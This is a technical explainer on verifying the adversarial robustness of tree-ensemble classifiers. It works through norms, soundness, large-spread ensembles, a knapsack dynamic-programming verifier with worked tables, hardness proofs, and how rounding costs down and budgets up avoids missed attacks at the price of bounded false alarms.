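# Rounding distances and budgets in robustness verification

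## What a robustness verifier decides and the two ways it can be wrong

Robustness verification is the part of machine-learning security that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or handwritten 2s and 6s. A trained classifier can be right about an input but wrong about a near copy, and an attacker who finds such a copy of a spam message can get it past a spam filter. A robustness verifier is an algorithm that takes a classifier, a correctly classified input and a limit on how far the attacker may change that input, and decides whether any permitted change produces a wrong answer.

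Exact decisions can take a very long time, so many verifiers round the numbers they work with. This makes them faster but occasionally wrong. Rounding in one direction can make a verifier fail to certify a robust input, while rounding in the other can make it certify an input that an attacker can break.

### Attacks, norms and budgets

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made when the model is in use, that causes a wrong prediction. The input is a list of numbers called features (pixel brightnesses, word counts, packet sizes), and the size of the change is a distance between the old list and the new one. There are several reasonable ways to measure it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, worked with four, each of which favours a different style of attack. Suppose an attacker turns the two-feature input (13, 12) into (10, 8),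 moving the first feature by 3 and the second by 4:

| Norm | Rule | Size of this change | Attacks that it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | few features, by modest amounts |
| L2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 | small changes over more features |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | small changes to every feature at once |

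L1 and L2 are both Lp norms. For any finite p of at least 1, the Lp norm raises the size of each feature's change to the p-th power, adds the results and takes the p-th root.

The budget, k, is the largest distance by which the attacker may change the input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that distance. The change in the table is within an L2 budget of 5 but exceeds an L1 budget of 5. The right norm depends on what real attackers can do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that L0 suits an attacker who can change only a few features. A model that resists L-infinity attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks in another norm. L-infinity is useless for yes-or-no features because flipping one feature or all of them gives a distance of 1.

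The scale of the features also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked network intrusion detectors whose features were on a standardised logarithmic scale. On that scale, a seemingly small L-infinity budget of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 allowed about a fivefold increase.

A classifier is robust on a given input if it classifies that input correctly and gives the same answer for every other input within the budget. This is a local property, so a robustness figure for a whole model is the percentage of test inputs on which it holds. The minimal adversarial distance is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model misclassifies. The classifier is robust on a correctly classified input exactly when this distance exceeds the budget. Deciding robustness is about as hard as finding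 the distance, because a method that can decide robustness for every budget can find the distance by binary search, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A verifier misses an attack when it declares an input robust although an attack exists within the budget. It raises a false alarm when no such attack exists but it answers "not robust", answers "unknown", runs out of time, or otherwise fails to declare the input robust.

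A verifier is sound if it never misses an attack and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that never declares an input robust is sound and one that always does is complete. The two errors have very different consequences. A false alarm makes a good model look worse than it is by lowering its verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the verifier declares robust, while a missed attack leaves the user with a false guarantee.

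Papers differ in how they use "sound" and "complete". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define them as above and note that others do not. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reserve "complete" for algorithms that report all correct properties and contrast it with both "unsound" and "incomplete", so the word covers both soundness and completeness. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) comes close to the usage here. It requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that any violation it reports be real. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead makes genuine counterexamples a requirement of soundness, so a verifier that reports a false counterexample is unsound by its definition but only incomplete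 by the one used here.

People who check source code for bugs sometimes reverse the meanings of "sound" and "complete". The coding-standard pages of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) define an analysis tool as complete if it finds every violation and sound if it raises no false alarms. Yannis Smaragdakis explains the reversal in lecture slides on program analysis by noting that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. A verifier is meant to prove that no bug exists and a bug finder is meant to list the bugs, so missing a bug makes the verifier unsound and the bug finder incomplete.

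The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are also ambiguous. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses "false negative" for a missed violation. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses it for the opposite error, a robust input that the verifier fails to certify.

### The rule of direction

A verifier declares an input robust when the recorded distance to every misclassified input is greater than the recorded budget. The recorded distances may be slightly off, and so may the budget. If errors can only make distances smaller and the budget larger, an otherwise exact verifier cannot miss a real attack. A real attack has a true distance d no greater than the true budget k. Its recorded distance is at most d and the recorded budget is at least k, so the attack is still within the recorded budget.

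In effect, the verifier models an attacker who can do everything the real one can and possibly a little more. If this stronger attacker fails, so does the real one, but it may succeed where the real one would have failed, which gives the user a false alarm. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues state the rule that a verifier for tree ensembles should under-estimate distances and over-estimate the budget, which occasionally flags a robust input as not robust. An approximation is called conservative if its errors can only be false alarms.

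An input whose minimal adversarial distance is 0.104 is robust, by a margin of 0.004, against an attacker with a budget of 0.1. A verifier that rounds the distance down to two decimals gets 0.10, which is within the budget, so it raises a false alarm. Padding the budget to 0.11 and keeping the distance exact has the same result. Rounding the distance up to 0.11 is the unsafe direction, but it gives the right verdict here, so a test on this input alone would make the unsafe verifier look better than the one that rounds down.

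If the attacker's budget is 0.105 instead, the attack at distance 0.104 is within it. A verifier that rounds the distance up to 0.11 places the attack outside the budget and certifies an input that the attacker can break. Rounding the budget down to 0.10 and leaving the distance exact causes the same error. A verifier that rounds the distance down to 0.10 again refuses the certificate, this time correctly.

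The rule also applies to the worst-case margin, which verifiers for neural networks often use. This margin is the most by which a wrong class's score can exceed the right class's score anywhere within the budget, and an input is robust if it is negative. Finding the exact margin usually takes too much computation, so an incomplete verifier computes an upper bound instead. As Maleki and Adibi explain, if the upper bound is negative, the true margin must be negative too, so the verifier misses no attacks. Overestimating the margin therefore prevents missed attacks, just as underestimating the distance an attacker has to cover does. However, a loose upper bound can be positive when the true margin is negative, which causes a false alarm.

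### Why an attack search cannot stand in for a verifier

An attack search instead tries one change after another until something fools the classifier. Any attack it finds is real, so it never labels a robust input as non-robust. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the input is robust, because the search may have missed one. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said of ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". If someone treats an unsuccessful search as a verdict of "robust", the search becomes a complete but unsound verifier, as Szász and colleagues note, provided that it runs on the model exactly as deployed.

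A search gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, and a sound verifier gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be very loose. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared several searches with exact answers on a large tree ensemble trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measuring changes in the L-infinity norm. The paper's own search, which exploits the structure of trees, found attacks about twice as large as the true minimum. Three methods that do not use that structure found larger attacks: Cube's were 4 times the minimum, HSJA's about 8 times and SignOPT's about 14 times. Someone who relied on SignOPT alone, with a budget of five times the true minimum, would typically have found no attack and concluded that the model was safe. The exact method took 375 seconds per input, while the tree-specific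 search took a quarter of a second, which helps explain why people settle for searches.

The share of inputs that a sound verifier certifies is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share that survives a strong attack is an upper bound. In one MNIST example from Maleki and Adibi, two verifiers run in sequence certified 36% of inputs, while the upper bound was 48%. For the 12% of inputs between these bounds, nobody knows whether the verifiers raised a false alarm or the search missed an attack.

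Zaro tried to close such a gap with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact way to search for attacks that can take exponential time in the worst case. After running several ordinary searches against two tree-based intrusion detectors, Zaro gave a sample of malicious traffic records to a MILP solver, which had to find a change within the budget that evaded the detector or prove that none existed. With a budget of 0.5, the share of records that the random forest would catch despite any permitted change was between 98.8% and 99.3%, and for the other detector, an XGBoost model, it was between 99.3% and 99.7%. These are ranges because the solver left 49 records undecided across all runs. It ran out of time on some, and on others it proposed an attack that failed to fool the real model, which in principle should not happen with an exact method.

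### Trees and their leaves

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of threshold tests, each on a single feature. One example tree first tests whether x1 ≤ 10. If not, the input ends in leaf C. If so, a second split tests whether x2 ≤ 8 and sends the input to leaf A or leaf B. Each leaf holds a score, and the tree predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (13, 12) from earlier, whose true class is negative, lands in leaf C, and the tree classifies it correctly.

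| Leaf | Score | Box | Change needed from (13, 12) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | x1 ≤ 10 and x2 ≤ 8 | −3, −4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | −0.1 | x1 ≤ 10 and x2 > 8 | −3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | −0.5 | x1 > 10, any x2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each test on the path to a leaf limits the range of one feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box, with each feature inside some interval, possibly an unbounded one. The change a feature needs to enter the box is zero if its value already lies in the interval, and otherwise the gap to the nearer end. Wang and colleagues prove that making all these changes together gives the shortest distance to the box in any of the norms. When a feature must rise above a threshold, it has to end up strictly greater, so Calzavara and colleagues use the smallest floating-point number greater than the gap.

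To verify a single tree, a verifier computes the distance to every leaf of the wrong class and keeps the smallest. Only leaf A gives a wrong answer here, so its row contains the minimal adversarial distances. The input is robust against an L1 attacker with a budget of 6, but not against an L2 attacker with the same budget. With n leaves and d features, the computation takes on the order of n × d steps. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) reduces this to order n for any Lp norm, because each step down the tree changes the interval of only one feature, so the distance needs only a small update.

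Practical models rarely consist of one tree. Random forests and the boosted ensembles produced by the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries are additive ensembles, which add up the scores of many trees and compare the total with a threshold. The trees may be as small as decision stumps, which have one split and two leaves. Moving the input to leaf B raises the total by 0.4, which does not change that tree's own decision but could change the decision of an ensemble whose total was just below the threshold.

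The verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Chen and colleagues note that K trees with n leaves each have up to n^K combinations. For 100 trees of 32 leaves, that is about 10^150. Most of these are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, so no input could reach all the leaves at once, but finding the possible ones also takes computation.

Except under L-infinity, the attacker also has to divide the budget among features. With an L1 budget of 5, the attacker could change the first feature by 3 to reach leaf B, or the second by 4 to reach a useful leaf in some other tree, but not both, because the changes add up to 7. An L-infinity budget of 4 allows both changes. When Wang and colleagues extended an L-infinity verifier to other norms, they had to add a check that the common region of the chosen boxes lies within the budget, because checking each box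 separately was no longer enough.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and exact solvers can be slow in practice. Calzavara and colleagues gave a MILP solver ten seconds per input on boosted ensembles trained to detect web spam. With attackers limited to changing at most three features, the solver timed out on more than 90% of the inputs.

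## Exact verification as a knapsack problem

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured exact verification times for tree ensembles on several datasets and found that they rose exponentially, or as a large power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Much of the difficulty comes from trees that interact because they test the same features. If the trees never interact, a verifier can analyse each one separately and then work out how an attacker would best divide a limited budget among them.

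### Costs and gains

The adversarial gain of a leaf is how far the ensemble's total score moves towards the wrong class when the attacker pushes the input into that leaf. In the example tree from the previous section, moving the negative input (13, 12) from leaf C to leaf A raises the score from −0.5 to +0.6, so leaf A has a gain of 1.1. Leaf B has a gain of 0.4. For an input of the positive class, a leaf has a positive gain if it lowers the score.

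Each leaf also has a cost. For Lp norms with finite p ≥ 1, such as L1 and L2, the cost is the p-th power of the distance to the leaf, which makes costs add up over features. Under L2, for example, leaf A has a cost of 3² + 4² = 25. For L0, the cost is the number of features the attacker has to change.

Under L1, leaf A is at distance 7 and leaf B is at distance 3. Leaf A has the larger gain, but leaf B leaves more of the budget for other trees, so neither is always the better choice. This trade-off doesn't arise in ensembles that decide by majority vote, because every flipped tree is worth one vote. The verifier in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* therefore only has to sort the trees by the distance needed to flip them and check whether the budget covers the closest majority, which is not enough when trees have scores instead of votes.

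Calzavara and colleagues treat the attacker's choice as a version of the knapsack problem. In the standard problem, each item has a weight and a value, and you pack the most valuable set of items into a bag that can hold a limited weight. Here the items are leaves, their weights are costs and their values are adversarial gains. The bag's capacity is the budget raised to the p-th power, or the budget itself for L0. Unlike in the standard problem, the attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree, because an input reaches only one leaf in each.

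In symbols, let leaf j of tree i have cost c(i, j) and gain g(i, j), and let z(i, j) be 1 if the attacker chooses that leaf and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

- maximise the sum of z(i, j) × g(i, j) over all leaves,
- keep the sum of z(i, j) × c(i, j) at or below k^p,
- keep the sum of z(i, j) within each tree at or below 1.

Let Γ be the maximum, S the ensemble's total for the original input, and τ the threshold at or above which the ensemble predicts the positive class. A correctly classified negative input is robust exactly when S + Γ < τ, and a correctly classified positive input is robust exactly when S − Γ ≥ τ. Some ensembles convert the total into a probability first, but this changes nothing as long as a higher total always means a higher probability.

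The same formulation can handle an attacker who controls only some of the features. Calzavara and colleagues give an infinite cost to any leaf that requires changing a feature the attacker doesn't control. They used this for a detector of Twitter spam accounts, where a spammer could easily manipulate only 8 of the 15 features.

### Large-spread ensembles

Adding up distances and gains is only correct if attacks on different trees do not interfere with each other. Suppose two trees both test whether x1 ≤ 10, and x1 is 13. Lowering x1 by 3 crosses both thresholds and gives both gains. A knapsack that counted the 3 once for each tree would put the total distance at 6, so with an L1 budget of 5 the verifier would miss the attack.

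Attacks can also be incompatible. In an example from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, x1 is 11, the attacker can change it by at most 2, and two trees have thresholds at 10 and 12. The attacker can flip one tree by lowering x1 to 10 or the other by raising x1 above 12, but not both. A verifier that treated these attacks as compatible could raise a false alarm.

Large-spread ensembles avoid both problems. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's budget. The attacker can move a feature from x to anywhere between x − k and x + k. This interval has length 2k, so it cannot contain thresholds for that feature from two different trees. The attacker can therefore cross that feature's thresholds in at most one tree. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

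The example's third tree has a threshold at 17, which is 5 away from the threshold at 12. An attacker with a budget of 2 can't flip both trees, because their thresholds are more than 4 apart. If x1 is 14, the attacker can flip only the tree with the threshold at 12. If x1 is 16, the attacker can flip only the tree with the threshold at 17. If x1 is 15, the attacker can flip neither.

The lowest-cost attack that reaches a given leaf changes only the features that must cross a threshold. In a large-spread ensemble, the lowest-cost attacks on different trees therefore change different features. The attacker can combine these attacks without them interfering with each other, and the total cost is the sum of their costs.

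An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough. The condition then requires that no two trees use the same feature.

Ensembles of decision stumps do not need the restriction. Wang and colleagues group the stumps by feature and add up the scores within each group. The thresholds divide the feature's range into intervals, and moving the feature into a given interval takes a certain amount of perturbation and changes the total score by a certain amount. The attacker chooses one interval per feature, which is again a knapsack problem, with features in place of trees.

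### What the restriction demands of training

Ordinary training does not usually produce large-spread ensembles. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that in random forests trained with standard software, any two trees were enough to break the condition. The paper suggests this happens because the trees keep reusing a few important features, often with the same thresholds. It also proves that choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

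Their training method therefore moves thresholds. It starts with one tree from an ordinary forest and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features, pushing conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. This can create new conflicts, so the method repeats the adjustment and discards the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds. Large ensembles are harder to build this way because they contain more thresholds. Dividing the features among groups of trees can help. For example, an ensemble of 100 trees could consist of four groups of 25, each with its own features, so that trees in different groups cannot conflict.

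Calzavara and colleagues instead built the condition into LightGBM's training algorithm. Once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot use a threshold too close to it for the same feature. This leaves later trees with fewer splits to choose from, and training may stop early because too few remain. In their main comparison with ordinary boosted ensembles, the restriction lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points.

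The condition can be strict. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.1, different trees' thresholds on it must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use that feature. Under L0, an ensemble cannot have more trees than features, not counting trees that make no splits.

The developer must also choose a norm and a budget before training. A model that is large-spread for one budget is also large-spread for any smaller budget in the same norm, but a larger budget may require a new model.

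### Filling in the table

The standard way to solve a knapsack problem with whole-number weights is dynamic programming, which builds the answer from a table of answers to smaller versions of the problem. The following example extends the earlier tree to an ensemble of three trees. The input is now (13, 12, 9, 6), its true class is negative, and the attacker has an L1 budget of 7.

Tree 1 is the example tree. Tree 2 tests x3 against thresholds of 7 and 5. Tree 3 is a stump that tests whether x4 ≤ 3. No two trees share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for any budget. The three trees currently give scores of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.35, which total −1.25. The ensemble predicts the positive class when the total is zero or above, so the attacker needs a gain of at least 1.25.

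| Tree | Leaf | Change needed | L1 cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | x1 from 13 to 10 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | A | x1 from 13 to 10, x2 from 12 to 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | D | x3 from 9 to 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | E | x3 from 9 to 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | F | x4 from 6 to 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Simple strategies fail here. An attacker who takes the largest gain first chooses leaf A, which uses the whole budget for a gain of 1.1. An attacker who takes the most gain per unit of budget chooses D and then F, for a gain of 1.0, which leaves too little budget for any other leaf. Neither attack changes the prediction, but that doesn't prove the input is robust.

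Let M(i, q) be the largest gain that the attacker can get from the first i trees at a total cost of at most q. With no trees there is nothing to gain, so M(0, q) = 0 for every q. For each further tree, Calzavara and colleagues use a recurrence that amounts to the following:

M(i, q) = the larger of M(i − 1, q) and the best value of M(i − 1, q − c) + g,

where the best value is over all leaves of tree i that have a positive gain g and a cost c of at most q. The term M(i − 1, q) covers the case in which the attacker leaves tree i alone. Otherwise, the attacker pays c for a leaf of tree i and spends what remains, q − c, as well as possible on the earlier trees. This works because an attack on tree i cannot undo or cheapen an attack on an earlier tree.

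| Trees considered | q = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.3** |

The entry for trees 1 and 2 with q = 7 is 1.2, the largest of three values. Leaving tree 2 alone gives 1.1, from the row above. Choosing D uses 2 and leaves 5 for tree 1, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Choosing E uses 4 and leaves 3 for tree 1, which gives 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2.

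The bottom right entry is Γ = 1.3, so the attacker can raise the total from −1.25 to +0.05, and the input is not robust. The verifier recovers the attack by working backwards. The 1.3 came from choosing leaf F, which left a budget of 4 for the first two trees, and the best use of that budget was leaf E. The attack therefore changes the input to (13, 12, 5, 3), which still reaches the same leaf in tree 1.

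The bottom row also gives the answer for smaller budgets. With a budget of 6, the largest gain is only 1.0, which leaves the total at −0.25, so the input is robust. Every cost in the example is a whole number, so the minimal adversarial distance is exactly 7.

### Running time

Apart from the starting row of zeros, the table has one row for each of the m trees. The number of columns depends on the scaled budget, K, which is the budget's p-th power divided by the step between one column and the next. The step is 1 in the example, so K is 7. To fill in an entry, the verifier looks at each leaf of one tree. With at most L leaves per tree, the running time is of order

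m × K × L.

A tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves, so Calzavara and colleagues write 2^D in place of L. Finding the cost of every leaf beforehand takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the ensemble, which adds little to the total running time.

For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a scaled budget of 1,000, the verifier makes about 3.2 million comparisons instead of checking up to 10^150 combinations of leaves. This works because, under the large-spread condition, the verifier has to track only how much of the budget the earlier trees have used, not which of their leaves the attacker chose.

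### How the norm changes the problem

The same three trees give different results in different norms. For L-infinity, the costs below are plain distances.

| Norm | Costs of B, A, D, E, F | Cost of a combined attack | Cheapest successful attack | Minimal adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3, 4, 2, 4, 3 | largest of the costs | B, D and F | 3 |
| L0 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | sum | E and F | 2 |
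| L1 | 3, 7, 2, 4, 3 | sum | E and F | 7 |
| L2 | 9, 25, 4, 16, 9 | sum | B, D and F | √22, about 4.69 |

L-infinity needs no table, because the attacker does not have to divide the budget. For each tree, the verifier finds the largest gain among the leaves within the budget, then adds up these gains. With an L-infinity budget of 3, for example, the attacker can reach B, D and F together for a total gain of 1.4. Calzavara and colleagues show that this procedure takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

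L0 distance counts the features an attacker changes, so it is already a whole number. An attacker can change at most d features in an input with d features, so the table needs at most d + 1 columns and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the input. For stump ensembles, Wang and colleagues found a method that needs no table. Each changed feature adds 1 to the distance, so the verifier finds the most damaging change to each feature, sorts the features by damage and takes the top k.

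L1 and L2 are harder because thresholds and feature values are usually real numbers. The example has whole-number costs only because its input and thresholds are whole numbers. If every cost had three decimal places, the verifier could multiply the costs and the budget's p-th power by 1,000 and still get an exact answer, but the table would have about 1,000 times as many columns. Costs in real models can have many more decimal places, so the verifier may have to round them to keep the table manageable.

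### Why exact verification is still NP-hard

The large-spread condition makes verification much easier, but the problem remains NP-hard for L1, L2 and every other Lp norm with finite p ≥ 1. A polynomial-time algorithm for it exists only if P = NP, meaning that a computer can solve every problem in polynomial time if it can check the solutions in polynomial time.

NP-hardness alone does not show that exact verification must take exponential time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody had settled the question by late November 2026. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that researchers had often used to argue that particular problems require exponential time.

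Wang and colleagues proved hardness by turning any knapsack problem into a verification problem. Suppose the question is whether some set of items weighs at most W and is worth at least V. Their construction gives each item its own feature and stump. To cross the threshold for an item of weight w, the attacker must move the feature by the p-th root of w, which adds exactly w to the p-th power of the total distance. Crossing it lowers the ensemble's score by the item's value. The score starts at V, and the budget is the p-th root of W.

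The attacker can then bring the score down to zero or below exactly when a suitable set of items exists. If a verifier could always decide quickly whether such an attack exists, it could also solve the knapsack problem quickly. Wang and colleagues published this proof in 2020, before anyone had defined large-spread ensembles, but it applies to them because each stump has its own feature, so no two trees can conflict.

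Calzavara and colleagues gave a separate proof for large-spread ensembles based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up exactly to a target G. Their L1 construction also uses one stump per number. The stump for a number s has its threshold at s and adds s to the score if the attacker crosses that threshold. The ensemble predicts the wrong class once the score reaches G, and the attacker's budget is also G. If the list has m numbers, every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), slightly above zero.

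With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, every feature starts at 1/4. If the target is 8, the attacker can reach a score of 8 by crossing the thresholds at 3 and 5. This requires a total change of just over 2.75 + 4.75 = 7.5, which is within the budget. If the target is 7, no subset adds up to it. Crossing both thresholds would now exceed the budget, and the highest score within the budget is 6, so the input is robust.

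The same reasoning works for any list. Each stump's gain is almost equal to the amount of the budget it uses. A successful attack needs chosen numbers that add up to at least G. The small head starts on the features reduce the total budget used by less than 1, so the numbers in any set that fits within the budget must add up to less than G + 1. Since the numbers are whole, their sum must be exactly G.

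Calzavara and colleagues extend the theorem to other norms, but two parts of the extension do not work as printed. For p above 1, they raise the numbers to the p-th power. With the numbers 3 and 4, a target of 5 and p = 2, the attacker can break the resulting ensemble because 9 + 16 = 25, even though no subset of 3 and 4 adds up to 5. The conclusion still holds because the proof by Wang and colleagues, which uses p-th roots instead, covers these norms.

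The L0 part has a more serious problem because its construction creates s features for each number s. A single 50-digit number would require at least 10^49 features, so the construction cannot run in polynomial time. The L0 table also solves L0 verification of large-spread ensembles in polynomial time, so this task cannot be NP-hard unless P = NP.

### Pseudo-polynomial time

A running time of m × K × L is consistent with the hardness proofs for L1 and L2 because it grows with the value of K, which can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write K down. Fifty numbers of 50 digits each fit on a page, but a subset-sum problem built from them could require a table with around 10^50 columns. Adding one digit to each number makes the input about 2% longer but multiplies the number of columns by ten.

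The table algorithm therefore runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in how many digits they have. It is fast when the scaled budget is small. The hardness proofs do not rule out such an algorithm because they rely on problems with very large numbers. Knapsack and subset sum are also NP-hard, and both have had pseudo-polynomial algorithms for decades.

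Unrestricted tree ensembles are hard to verify for a different reason, which is that their trees can share features. A developer could build an ensemble in which each yes-no feature stands for a variable in a logical formula and each tree checks one clause, adding 1 to the score if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. If the ensemble changes its answer only when every clause is true, finding an attack means satisfying the whole formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Rounding would not help, because each tree's score is already 0 or 1.

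In a large-spread ensemble, the number of digits in the costs is the only obstacle to fast exact verification. A verifier can run in polynomial time by rounding the costs to fewer digits, but it must round in a direction that cannot make it miss an attack.

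## Rounding distances down without missing an attack

Calzavara and colleagues give a rule for fitting real-numbered costs into the knapsack table. The verifier multiplies every leaf's cost and the budget's p-th power by the same power of ten, then rounds each cost down to a whole number and the budget up. With a factor of 100, an L1 cost of 0.0349 becomes 3.49 and then 3, and an L1 budget of 0.105 becomes 10.5 and then 11.

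Multiplying by 100 amounts to counting in steps of 0.01. The step size is the rounding unit, s. The notation ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number, and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. A leaf with cost c has a rounded cost of ⌊c/s⌋, and the last column of the table is number ⌈k^p/s⌉. The verifier fills in the table as before, without rounding the gains.

Only L1, L2 and the other Lp norms with finite p ≥ 1 need this treatment.

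### Why the rule misses no attack

Suppose a real attack pushes the input into leaves of r different trees, at true costs c1, c2, …, cr. The attack is within the budget, so these costs add up to at most k^p. Therefore

⌊c1/s⌋ + … + ⌊cr/s⌋ ≤ (c1 + … + cr)/s ≤ k^p/s ≤ ⌈k^p/s⌉.

The first inequality holds because rounding down never increases a number, and the last holds because rounding up never decreases one. So the attack still fits into the rounded table. The table's final entry is the largest gain of any combination that fits, so it is at least as large as the true maximum, Γ. If this gain is too small to change the prediction, no real attack can change it.

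The argument holds for any s. If s is larger than k^p, every leaf within the attacker's reach has a rounded cost of zero, and the verifier adds up the largest gain from each tree, as if the attacker had a full budget for each tree separately. This bound is crude but sound, and Wang and colleagues use it when they train boosted trees against attacks because it takes very little time to compute.

Distances that round down to zero need care in the program. The textbook knapsack recurrence assumes positive weights, so it fills column 0 with zeros and starts from column 1. After rounding, the attacker may be able to reach several leaves without using any budget, so column 0 can contain positive gains. A program that fills it with zeros could miss an attack that combines such a leaf with one that uses up the whole budget. The recurrence that Calzavara and colleagues give for trees avoids this problem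 because it also applies to column 0.

If a leaf requires changes to several features, the verifier should add up their contributions to the distance before rounding down. Two L1 changes of 0.016 and 0.017 add up to 0.033, which is 3 whole steps of 0.01. Rounding them separately gives 1 + 1 = 2 steps. Both results are safe, but the second underestimates the distance more than necessary.

### How far over the budget a false alarm can be

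Calzavara and colleagues say that the rule occasionally causes false alarms, without giving a limit on how far over the budget an attack can be and still fit into the table. The limit follows from the size of the rounding errors. Rounding down removes less than one unit from each cost, and rounding up adds less than one unit to the budget. If a combination of leaves in r trees has a true total cost of C and fits into the table, then

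C/s < ⌊c1/s⌋ + … + ⌊cr/s⌋ + r ≤ ⌈k^p/s⌉ + r < k^p/s + r + 1.

Multiplying by s gives

C < k^p + (r + 1)s.

A false alarm occurs when such a combination changes the prediction but no real attack exists. The combination's true cost must then be above k^p, or it would be a real attack. The false-alarm band therefore runs from a cost of k^p to k^p + (r + 1)s.

Suppose an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.1 has to flip three trees to change the prediction, each at a distance of 0.0349. The total distance is 0.1047, so the input is robust. With a unit of 0.01, each flip counts as 3 steps, so the three flips use 9 of the 10 steps in the budget and the verifier raises a false alarm. With a unit of 0.001, each flip counts as 34 steps, and the total of 102 exceeds the budget of 100, so the verifier certifies the input. This matches the formula, which puts the top of the band at 0.14 for the larger unit,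 above the total distance, and at 0.104 for the smaller unit, below it.

A combination of attacks inside the band does not always cause a false alarm. Two attacks at 0.041 and 0.071 have a total distance of 0.112, which is well within the band for a unit of 0.01. They count as 4 + 7 = 11 steps, so the verifier correctly rejects the combination. The result depends on how much the rounding removes in total, which is only 0.002 here, compared with 0.0147 for the three attacks at 0.0349.

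An attack on a single tree cannot cause a false alarm in this verifier, because the verifier discards every leaf whose exact distance is greater than the budget before it builds the table. A false alarm therefore needs leaves from at least two trees, each within the budget on its own, whose combined distance exceeds it.

The band widens with the number of trees that the attacker has to flip, so a unit that is small compared with the budget can still be too large if many small changes add up. Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees, each with a useful leaf at an L1 distance of 0.009, and the attacker needs all 100 to change the prediction. The true total distance is 0.9, nine times the budget of 0.1. With a unit of 0.01, each distance rounds down to zero, and the table gives a total of zero for the whole attack.

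### Rounding the budget down as well

The verifier can also round the budget down without missing an attack. The rounded costs are whole numbers, so their sum is too. For a real attack, this sum is at most k^p/s, so it is also at most ⌊k^p/s⌋. The attack therefore still fits in a table that stops at column ⌊k^p/s⌋.

Rounding the budget down is safe only if the verifier also rounds distances down to multiples of the same unit. In the earlier example, rounding a budget of 0.105 down to 0.10 hid an attack at distance 0.104 because the verifier left the attack's distance exact. If it had also rounded the distance down to whole steps of 0.01, the attack would have used 10 steps and fitted the budget of 10.

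With the budget rounded down, the "+ 1" disappears from the limit:

C < s × ⌊k^p/s⌋ + rs ≤ k^p + rs.

Rounding the budget down instead of up makes a difference only when the budget is not a whole number of steps. With an L1 budget of 0.105 and a unit of 0.01, two attacks at distances 0.055 and 0.065 total 0.12, which exceeds the budget. Their distances round down to 5 and 6 steps, or 11 in total. They fit a budget rounded up to 11 steps, which can cause a false alarm, but not one rounded down to 10.

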